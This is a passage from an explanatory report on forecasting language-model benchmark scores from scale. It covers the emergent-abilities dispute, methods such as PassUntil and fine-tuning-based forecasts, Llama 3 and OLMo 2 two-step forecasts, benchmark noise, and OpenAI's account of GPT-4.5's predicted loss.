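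In software, for example, one wrong character can stop a program from running, and a developer worried about malware needs to know whether the malware works. Partial success can still matter, since a skilled user might fix the last mistake. But a developer who forecasts that a model will get 98% of tokens right still doesn't know how often its programs will run. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people care about, and advise anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score to use enough test data to detect very low success rates.

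### Whether a change is smooth and whether anyone could date it

The dispute conflates two questions: whether a model's underlying ability grows smoothly with scale, and whether someone with access only to smaller models could have predicted when the score would rise. The second question matters more to a developer preparing safeguards.

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly give evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale. They also call the improvement predictable, but the predictions they tested were about how existing models' scores would change with a different metric, test size or answer length. They did not forecast the score of a model that had not yet been trained.

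Even if progress is smooth and the formula p^L is exactly right, it can be hard to predict when a model will succeed at a long task. Suppose a task needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and a developer forecasts that its next model will get each one right with probability 0.98. The forecast success rate is 13%. If the true probability turns out to be 0.99, the actual success rate is 37%. The per-token forecast was off by only one percentage point, which is excellent by most standards, but the forecast success rate was about a third of the actual one.

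On the other hand, it might be easy to predict when an abrupt change will occur. If a developer knew that a skill appears at a loss of 2.2, and could forecast loss as accurately as OpenAI and Marin have, it could estimate how much compute would produce the skill. But the threshold is hard to find. Du's team found it by training models past it, which a developer seeking early warning of a dangerous skill would want to avoid.

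### Looking for rare successes in small models

Hu and colleagues kept all-or-nothing scoring but measured success rates much more finely. In their method, PassUntil, a model keeps answering a question until one or two of its answers pass, up to a limit of around 100,000 attempts. Its success rate is the number of passes divided by attempts. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can detect its success rate of 0.002%.

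They then fitted the success rate to this curve, in which N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants:

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

This is essentially the law OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding scores, with size in place of compute. Hu and colleagues fitted it to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They tried two methods, fitting the average score on each benchmark and fitting each question separately before adding up the results. For questions that small models never solved, the second method used the loss on the reference answer as a guide.

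| Benchmark and training text | Actual score | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question | Relative error of the question-by-question forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and other text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and other text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and other text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | +19% |

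The abstract reports the 0.05% error, the lowest of the four. On Emoji Movie, the only one of these tasks that researchers commonly cite as emergent, the question-by-question forecast was off by 19%, and the simpler method did better. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in compute. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

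PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect. It also had problems with eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates grew faster with model size than the scaling law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed 100,000 times in a row, which left too few data points to judge. Hu and colleagues could fit a curve to the results from the first five tasks afterwards, but they did not forecast those results.

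The researchers suggest that a model may contain more than one mechanism for solving a task, and that a mechanism that is weak in small models can become the stronger one in large models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mechanism succeeds at a rate of e^(−5 × N^(−0.2)) and another at e^(−50 × N^(−1)), where N is model size, and that the model does as well as the better of the two. Between N = 1 and N = 10, the first mechanism does better, and the success rate rises from 0.7% to 4.3%. A forecaster who extended that trend to N = 100 would predict 14%, but the second mechanism would by then succeed 61% of the time. The researchers call their own test of this idea superficial, but if the idea is right, even a perfect fit to small models could badly underestimate a large one.

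### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell and colleagues worked on the hardest version of the problem, in which every available model is at chance and the forecaster has to say when a later one will do better. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes its score leave chance at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model, and that more examples move this point further. They modelled the score as flat down to a certain loss, E, and rising in a straight line below it. The position of E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

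E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecaster estimates the constants k, α and C by fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data, then extends the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should start to succeed at the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted this curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point. To test how far ahead the method could forecast, they removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit, a few at a time, until the forecasts failed.

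| Benchmark | Compute at which the score rose, relative to the largest run needed for a successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are real forecasts from models that could barely do the tasks, if at all, and nobody had systematically managed that before. But Snell and colleagues themselves say the forecasts fall far short of the thousandfold reach of OpenAI's coding forecast, which covered problems that small models could sometimes solve. The GSM8K result is also a little shaky, because one forecast narrowly failed while another that used less compute succeeded.

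An error of 0.1 nats can also be large. The same researchers used their method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored below 0.2%. They forecast that the score would start to rise about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which they estimated to mean about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this forecast because Meta had released no larger LLaMA 2. If 0.15 nats can separate 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 nats at that scale could put the forecast off by a whole generation of models.

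To predict a dangerous skill with this method, the developer would need training examples of the skill, which are risky to collect for bioweapons or malware. It would also be deliberately making its small models better at the task. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Luck in the training run

Hu's and Snell's teams forecast a model's ability from its size or loss, which assumes that a second run with the same design would turn out much like the first. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size. One task was adding numbers slightly longer than any in the training data.

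At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a steady climb or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the worst token in each answer, so scoring alone did not cause them.

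Suppose a developer trains one model at each of three sizes, and 20% of training runs succeed at the smallest size, 50% at the middle size and 80% at the largest. There is a 64% chance that the smallest model fails and every model from some larger size onward succeeds, which looks like an emergent ability. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Zhao and colleagues found something similar on a counting task, where average accuracy fell over some ranges of size although the successful runs kept improving. This kind of luck might explain some reversals like the one on Hindsight Neglect.

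Training many large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, randomly reset part of the last layers, and trained each model further from 80 different seeds. The text was mostly news with some MMLU questions mixed in. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to give answers in the required format, and the other scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or higher. The split therefore mainly shows that some runs learned how to answer a multiple-choice question and others did not, and it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

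If frontier models behave like this, a forecast made near the threshold of a skill should be a probability, because the developer will train its largest model only once and can't average over seeds. Luck matters less further above the threshold, where nearly every run succeeds. In the addition task, the first successful runs appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Training many small models might therefore give a developer early warning of a skill, by producing a rare success that a single run would probably have missed.

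### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled the matter. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues still called it one of the "most heated debates in modern AI". They dispute the scoring explanation because they found real differences between runs that continuous measures do not remove. They also dispute the usual account of emergence, because they found that the size at which one model's score jumps need not be the size at which the skill becomes learnable. The ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (March 2026), a set of slides from Stanford, summarised Schaeffer's answer to whether emergence is real as "no".

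The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that LLMs' abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole, and nobody can work them out from the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron performs. He thinks arguments over metrics and loss thresholds overlook this. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter a network as much as resetting all of them, and concludes that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire a given ability.

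That conclusion is too strong. Developers have forecast loss closely despite sensitivity to tiny changes, and Snell and colleagues predicted when scores on four benchmarks would rise above chance, though only a short way ahead. How far their success extends to frontier models is unknown. The largest model that they or Hu and colleagues used to check a forecast had 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3 in 2020.

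## Llama 3 and open models: forecasting benchmark scores in two steps

The largest model in those tests of emergent abilities had 13 billion parameters. Meta forecast a benchmark score for a model about 30 times that size, Llama 3 405B, which it released in July 2024. It first used training compute to predict the model's loss on the right answers to a test, then used that loss to predict the test score. Meta published the result for one benchmark and says the forecast was close. Other researchers have tried similar methods on smaller models, with much more mixed results, and released their data so outsiders can check how often the methods work.

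### Meta's forecast for Llama 3 405B

Meta describes the forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions.

For the compute-to-loss step, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The same compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a larger one on less, so Meta tried several sizes at each level of compute to find which gave the lowest loss. It then measured these models' loss on the right answers to ARC Challenge, adjusted for answer length. Meta fitted a straight line relating this loss to compute (presumably to the logarithm of compute, given the wide range) and extended the line to the planned model's compute.

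To convert loss into a benchmark score, Meta fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. When loss is high, the curve is flat, with scores near the level of random guessing. As loss falls, the score climbs steeply and then levels off near 100%. Meta fitted the curve to the small models and to its previous family, Llama 2, which included much larger models. Llama 2 was trained on different data and divided text into tokens differently, so Meta was assuming that the same loss would lead to the same score in both families.

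Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run, so the compute-to-loss step had to extrapolate by that factor. The loss-to-score step extrapolated much less far, because the largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but it shows the result in a plot and gives no number for the error.

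### The two steps in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the loss on the right answers falls by 0.10 with every tenfold increase in compute, and the questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. Suppose also that the developer fits this sigmoid, where L is the loss:

score = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(12 × (L − 0.70)))

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Loss on the right answers | Score |
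|---|---|---|---|
| Small run | 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 27.0% |
| Small run | 10²¹ | 0.90 | 31.2% |
| Small run | 10²² | 0.80 | 42.4% |
| Older, larger model | 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 82.6% |
| Planned model (forecast) | 10²⁵ | 0.50 | 93.8% |

The small runs cover only the bottom of the S-shaped curve. Many curves could pass through those three points, so the choice among them depends heavily on the older model's results.

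The same error in the forecast loss causes a larger error in the forecast score where the curve is steeper. If the planned model's loss turns out to be 0.45 instead of 0.50, its score will be 96.4%, which is 2.6 points above the forecast. If the developer had forecast a loss of 0.70 for a smaller model and the loss came out at 0.65, the score would be 73.4% instead of 62.5%, an error of 10.9 points.

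Meta's target was probably on the flat upper part of the curve, where an error in predicted loss has little effect on predicted accuracy. After post-training, Llama 3 405B scored 96.9% on ARC Challenge, and the 70B and 8B versions scored 94.8% and 83.4%. The forecast was for the 405B model before post-training, but that score was probably also near the top, so a guess of "above 90%" would have done well too. The accurate forecast is better evidence that loss followed its trend line over an impressive 3,800-fold increase in compute than that accuracy can be predicted from loss.

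Meta mentions forecasting "benchmarks" but shows a forecast only for ARC Challenge, so it may have made others that were less accurate. The paper's results table includes much harder tests that leave plenty of room for forecasting error, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the finished model scored 51.1%. A two-step forecast for GPQA would have been more informative.

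Meta also used small runs to choose its training data. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture of text, predicted how a large model would do on that mixture, and then checked the most promising candidate with a larger run. A forecast can be useful here even if every predicted score is wrong, as long as it ranks the mixtures correctly. But results from smaller models did not always carry over to larger ones. When Meta added practice problems from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH near the end of pre-training, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved on either.

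### What the loss on the right answer leaves out

A weakness of the loss-to-score step is that it uses only the loss on the right answer, while a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.30. One gives the most likely wrong answer 0.25 and gets the question right, while the other gives it 0.35 and gets the question wrong. Their losses on the right answer are identical, so any curve that maps this loss to a score predicts the same score for both.

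Schaeffer and colleagues found that this weakens the link between compute and performance on twelve benchmarks, not just ARC Challenge, and in five model families. Switching from right-or-wrong scoring to the Brier score did not restore the link, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers.

They measured the link separately for each question. Good and bad luck on individual questions tends to average out over a whole test, so a sigmoid can fit the total reasonably well. But the curve will still mislead if large models give more or less probability to wrong answers than small models did at the same point on the trend. This might happen when a wrong answer is plausible only to someone with some knowledge of the subject.

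Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler version of this idea, replacing the loss on the right answer with one that takes the wrong answers into account. The forecasting error on ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, fell from 9.4% to 5.4% for one of their models, but the error on the exam questions of MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. Including the wrong answers therefore doesn't help much if the resulting loss is harder to forecast.

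### A check on OLMo 2

Bhagia's team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, ran one of the clearest public tests of two-step forecasting. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of text for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the benchmark scores of two versions of OLMo 2, the institute's open model. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train those two models.

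Developers now often train a model on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run once it is finished. Compute alone cannot distinguish such a model from a larger one trained on less text. Bhagia and colleagues therefore forecast the loss from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

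E is the minimum loss, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The researchers fitted the five constants separately for each benchmark. They then fitted a sigmoid from loss to score, using about 1,400 checkpoints saved during the ladder runs. To fix the top of the curve, they added one artificial point with a score of 100% at a loss of zero.

| Benchmark | Error in forecast loss, 7B model | Error in forecast score, 7B model | Error in forecast score, 13B model |
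|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday scenes) | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

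These errors are relative to the true value. In absolute terms, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points on the first four benchmarks and off by about 4 points on average across all eight.

The size of the error at each step varied by benchmark. On OpenBookQA, the forecast loss was almost exactly right, but the sigmoid turned it into a poor forecast of the score. On CommonsenseQA, the forecast loss was well off, but the forecast score was much closer. On ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta reported its success, both steps erred. The ladder predicted too high a loss for the right answers, so the forecast score was too low, and the sigmoid would have missed by 7.6% even with the correct loss.

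The scores in this test also differ somewhat from those developers usually publish. Bhagia and colleagues evaluated each possible answer separately and counted the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The usual exam format lists the options and asks for a letter, which models with fewer than several billion parameters can't do reliably. A ladder of small models therefore shows almost no trend to extrapolate in that format. Choosing a format that small models can handle was sensible, but it leaves the harder task of forecasting scores in the usual format for later work.

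### Why averages are easier than single tasks

The most accurate benchmark forecasts are for averages over many tasks. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of web text. They predicted loss to within 0.7% using 300 times less compute than the target model, a figure often cited from the paper. To forecast benchmark scores, their small runs had to use more compute, and the reduction was about 20-fold.

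They used pre-training loss on general web text as the middle step, instead of the loss on a benchmark's right answers. From that they predicted the average error rate, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the forecasts were very good for the average over 17 tasks but often not for individual tasks.

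| Training text | 17-task average | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 82.0% |

The figures show each miss as a percentage of the true error rate. If a hypothetical model got 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a miss of 80% would mean the forecast was that it would get either 54% or 6% wrong.

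Average scores are easier to forecast than individual ones because errors tend to cancel out. If 17 forecasts are each off by about 8 points, independently of one another, their average will typically be off by about 8/√17, or 1.9 points. If a forecaster predicts 60% and 40% on two tasks and the results are 75% and 25%, the forecast average is exactly right even though each forecast is off by 15 points. An accurate average could therefore falsely reassure someone worried about one dangerous skill.

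Averaging forecasts over several benchmarks does not cancel errors that the forecasts share. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) made two-step forecasts for OLMo 2 13B on 30 benchmarks. They forecast the average over all 30 to within 2.3%, but their forecast for the average of six mathematics tests was off by 46.0%, more than their forecasts for two of those tests, GSM8K (38.6%) and Minerva MATH (11.9%). Small models can barely do any of this mathematics, so the forecasts were probably all wrong for the same reason. Some single tasks were also easier to forecast than the averages, particularly those where the model writes a short factual answer.

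Gadre's 0.05% error depended heavily on one 1.4-billion-parameter model, which used nearly nine-tenths of the compute in the small runs. When the researchers left that model out of the fit, the error rose to 10.64%. A forecast that relies this much on its largest pilot run would take a lot of compute to make for a frontier model, and the 0.05% was probably partly luck.

### How noise limits a forecast

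A model's benchmark score moves up and down during training even when the model is no longer improving much. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. If the final score depends partly on when training stops, no forecasting method can predict it exactly, and a very accurate forecast would be partly due to chance.

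To see how much this matters, they measured the noise in the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B on each of the 30 benchmarks and compared it with the forecast error. Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.65, so differences in noise statistically account for about 43% of the differences in error. Bhagia and colleagues had found a stronger correlation in their ladder, 0.82, between how much the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model fluctuated and the forecast error for the 7-billion-parameter model, though on only ten benchmarks. Their measure is available before the big run, so a developer could use it to decide which forecasts to trust.

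Small benchmarks are a related problem. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would score anywhere from about 46% to 54% on different sets of 500, just by chance. Adding questions doesn't always help if they are bad ones. Heineman and colleagues picked 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects that separated good models from bad ones clearly relative to their noise, and found that these made a more reliable test than all 57 together. They suspect that mislabelled questions are one cause, since ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratio of signal to noise. This is weak evidence, because about seven would overlap by chance.

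Forecasters can reduce noise by averaging the scores of several late checkpoints, which lowered the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. They can reduce it further by forecasting the loss on the right answer instead of the score. This lowered the error on 73% of benchmarks, including GSM8K (from 38.6% to 5.9%) and MBPP, a set of short programming problems (from 23.6% to 1.0%). On SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. However, the developer would still need to convert the forecast loss into a score to know how many problems the model would solve.

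### How many tasks follow a smooth trend

Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, but it also removes the tasks that small models can't do.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after they transformed the loss with an exponential, as Gadre's formula does. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. One of these was CommonsenseQA, which was among the 17 tasks Gadre chose, so Gadre's filter did not remove every irregular task.

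Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by sorting existing results by shape, so it is not a success rate for forecasts. A task can fail their test and still be predictable by another method. For example, they class a sigmoid as hard to extrapolate, but Meta and Bhagia's team built their forecasts on one. The models Lourie's team studied were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. A task on which they all score at chance will show no trend, even if larger models improve on it steadily.

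Their other findings are harder to dismiss. A forecaster who uses general pre-training loss as the middle step must choose which text to measure it on, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, models trained on RedPajama appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on program code.

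Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with those of a separate project that used some of the same training text and benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but followed a clean trend in the other project's, which gave models more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other project's scores showed no trend, apparently because its models' losses were too similar. A developer therefore can't assume that a benchmark is predictable just because another team found it so. Lourie and colleagues say that these problems reflect current practice and that better techniques may overcome them.

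### Forecasting the score straight from compute

Every two-step forecast carries errors from one step into the next. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argue that forecasters would do better to skip the loss altogether. Their formula, whose results on coding came up earlier, is:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is the score rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. In an invented example, a model scores 62.5% on a four-option test and another with ten times the compute scores 70%. The rescaled scores are 0.50 and 0.60, and their negative logarithms are 0.693 and 0.511. The second logarithm is 0.737 times the first, so another tenfold increase in compute should bring it down to 0.376, which corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.686, or 76.5% on the test.

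The researchers trained 130 models, fitted the direct formula to the smaller ones, and compared its forecasts with those of two-step methods on the same data. The direct formula was off by 2.0% of the true score on average, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step forecast. A better fit to the small models did not always produce a better forecast. On ARC Challenge, the two-step method with a sigmoid fitted the small models better than one of the direct formulas did, but extrapolated worse.

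Krajewski and colleagues describe the figures in this comparison as averages over all their benchmarks, but the 2.0% is exactly the average of their results on five multiple-choice tests (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, with the worst results in coding and mathematics. The direct formula may well be more accurate than the two-step method across all twelve too, but these figures don't show that.

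Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they predicted OLMo 2's scores in one step, the average error was more than 30 points, compared with 4 for two steps. The tests were very different, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Apple's largest models used at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, while OLMo 2 7B and 13B used about 80 and 200 times as much as the largest ladder run. Apple also kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed at 20 in its main test. OLMo 2 7B trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, and no ladder model had gone beyond 200. Apple's direct method might also do badly when extrapolating that far, or its formula might be better than the one Bhagia and colleagues tried. Nobody seems to have run a comparison that would show which explanation is right.

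### Why the optimists and the sceptics disagree

Each distance in this table runs from the largest model used in the fit to the largest target for which the study reports the error shown.

| Study | What it examined | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 3) | ARC Challenge, two steps | 3,800 times for loss, about 50 times for the score | Slight underestimate, no figure |
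| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks, two steps | 24 times | Off by 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight single tasks, two steps | 200 times | Off by about 4 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve single tasks, directly from compute | 6.7 times | Off by 2.0 points on average |
| Lourie and colleagues | Shape of the trend on 46 tasks | No forecast | 18 tasks predictable |

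Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. The optimistic results are mostly for averages, or for benchmarks on which small models already do better than chance, while Lourie's team included the other tasks too. The studies also measure success differently. An error of 5% can mean 5% of a model's loss, of its score, or of the share of questions it gets wrong. A model that scores 90% gets 10% of questions wrong, so a forecast of 88% is off by about 2% of the score but 20% of the share wrong.

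The forecasts also depend on the training data. The Apple team trained a second set of models on C4 alone, and their scores on coding and mathematics fell to the level of guessing, though the formula still fitted eight other benchmarks. A trend fitted on one mixture of text may not hold for another. None of these forecasts covers post-training.

Nearly everyone has tried to forecast ARC Challenge scores, and the results show how much accuracy depends on the details of the method. Meta reported a slight miss, and Krajewski's team missed by 1.3% of the true score. Bhagia's team missed by 17.5% on OLMo 2 13B, while Heineman's team, using many of the same small models, missed by 9.7% on the same target. More recently, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compared methods of extrapolating the benchmark's scores from early in the training of OLMo 3 7B to later in the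 same run. A curve based on loss was off by about 13 points, a sigmoid by 7, and the paper's own proxy metric by 2. On ARC Easy the order was different, and the loss-based curve was off by only 0.1 points. A researcher who already knows the score can usually find a method that fits it, but a developer has to choose one before the training run.

Meta and Bhagia's team used nearly the same method, but two differences may explain the gap between their results. Meta could use the Llama 2 models to fit the upper part of its sigmoid, whereas the ladder had no data above 1.3 billion parameters except the artificial point. Meta's target was also close to the maximum score, where errors in loss have little effect on the predicted score. Both forecasts were too low, which would be more worrying than forecasts that were too high if the benchmark measured a dangerous skill.

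### The distance to the 2026 frontier

Few frontier developers publish their training compute, so outsiders can't say exactly how much more the models of 2026 use than the models in these tests. At the prices that Denain and Wu assume, OpenAI's spending on final training runs in 2024 would have bought about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over several models. That is about 500 times the compute of OLMo 2 13B and about 5,000 times that of Apple's largest run. Spending has grown since, so the gap is probably wider now.

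Bhagia and colleagues also tested their ladder on one larger model, OLMo 2 32B, which used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The errors were larger than for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, although the benchmarks that were easier to forecast for those models were generally easier for this one too. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is the only model in these studies that was at the frontier when it came out, and the evidence from it is a single forecast on one benchmark, where the model scored close to the maximum.

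## GPT-4.5, 2025: predictable loss and disputed value

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI staff said it had performed as the company's scaling trends predicted. Three months earlier, reporters had written that the model, then called Orion, had disappointed people inside the company. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. The staff's and reporters' accounts could both be true, because a model can reach its forecast loss without being worth its price.

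### What OpenAI staff said about the forecast

Hours before GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave an interview, which Kantrowitz (2025) published the same day as *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. Chen said OpenAI uses all its previous models to project how a new one should perform, and that GPT-4.5 was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude". Asked whether returns to scale were tailing off, he said they were the same as before.

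Chen said the model's name came from the same trend. By OpenAI's convention, each whole version number stands for about 100 times more compute, so half a version stands for about ten times more. He gave no predicted figure, range or date, and did not say whether "performance" meant loss, benchmark scores or both. Outsiders therefore have less to check than they had for GPT-4, for which OpenAI published plots.

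In April 2025, Sam Altman discussed the training run in a recorded conversation with three members of the team. The quotations here come from machine-made transcripts, and Lockwood corrected some of their errors in his notes on the talk ("test laws" should be "test loss"). One speaker said GPT models have two defining features: developers can predict their test loss (the loss on text kept out of training), and a lower test loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes a speaker as saying the finished model had nuanced abilities that were "not in anyone's bingo card".

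So the team claimed to know how far the loss would fall but not which abilities the model would gain. Altman had said much the same before OpenAI trained its successor to GPT-4, in a *Financial Times* interview quoted by Thompson. He said the model's skills were "a fun guessing game" until the company trained it, and that predicting them mattered for safety.

The team's preferred test text was OpenAI's internal code, as it had been for GPT-4. But one speaker said the results of scaling studies depend heavily on the choice of metric, and a curve for code is little help in predicting whether a model gives good advice.

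### Changes during the run

The team planned for about a year before training and did several large trial runs to reduce the risk. It still started the main run with unresolved problems and made changes during it, some of which helped more than expected. One bug, which crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, came from a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Fixing it also fixed several faults that had seemed unrelated. Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI often stops its large runs, examines them and restarts them, and had done so with GPT-4 too.

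This makes it harder to say what the forecast predicted. If engineers investigate whenever the loss drifts above the expected curve, and keep fixing problems until it comes back, the final loss will be close to the curve partly because of their repairs and not only because of the original extrapolation. The warning signs were also ambiguous. One speaker said that about half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine.

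### Scores, preferences and price

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time, and with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in writing before answering).

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
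| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by 3.6 to 27.4 points. It was far behind o3-mini in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites an outside coding test from Aider, on which GPT-4.5 scored 45%, GPT-4o 23.1% and o3-mini 60.4%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60% on it with its reasoning mode off, so the lack of a reasoning mode can't fully explain GPT-4.5's weaker coding.

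OpenAI also asked testers to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 56.8% to 63.2% of queries, depending on the type of query. A model that was no better would get about 50%, so the advantage is real but modest. Chen had given slightly higher figures that day, about 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work.

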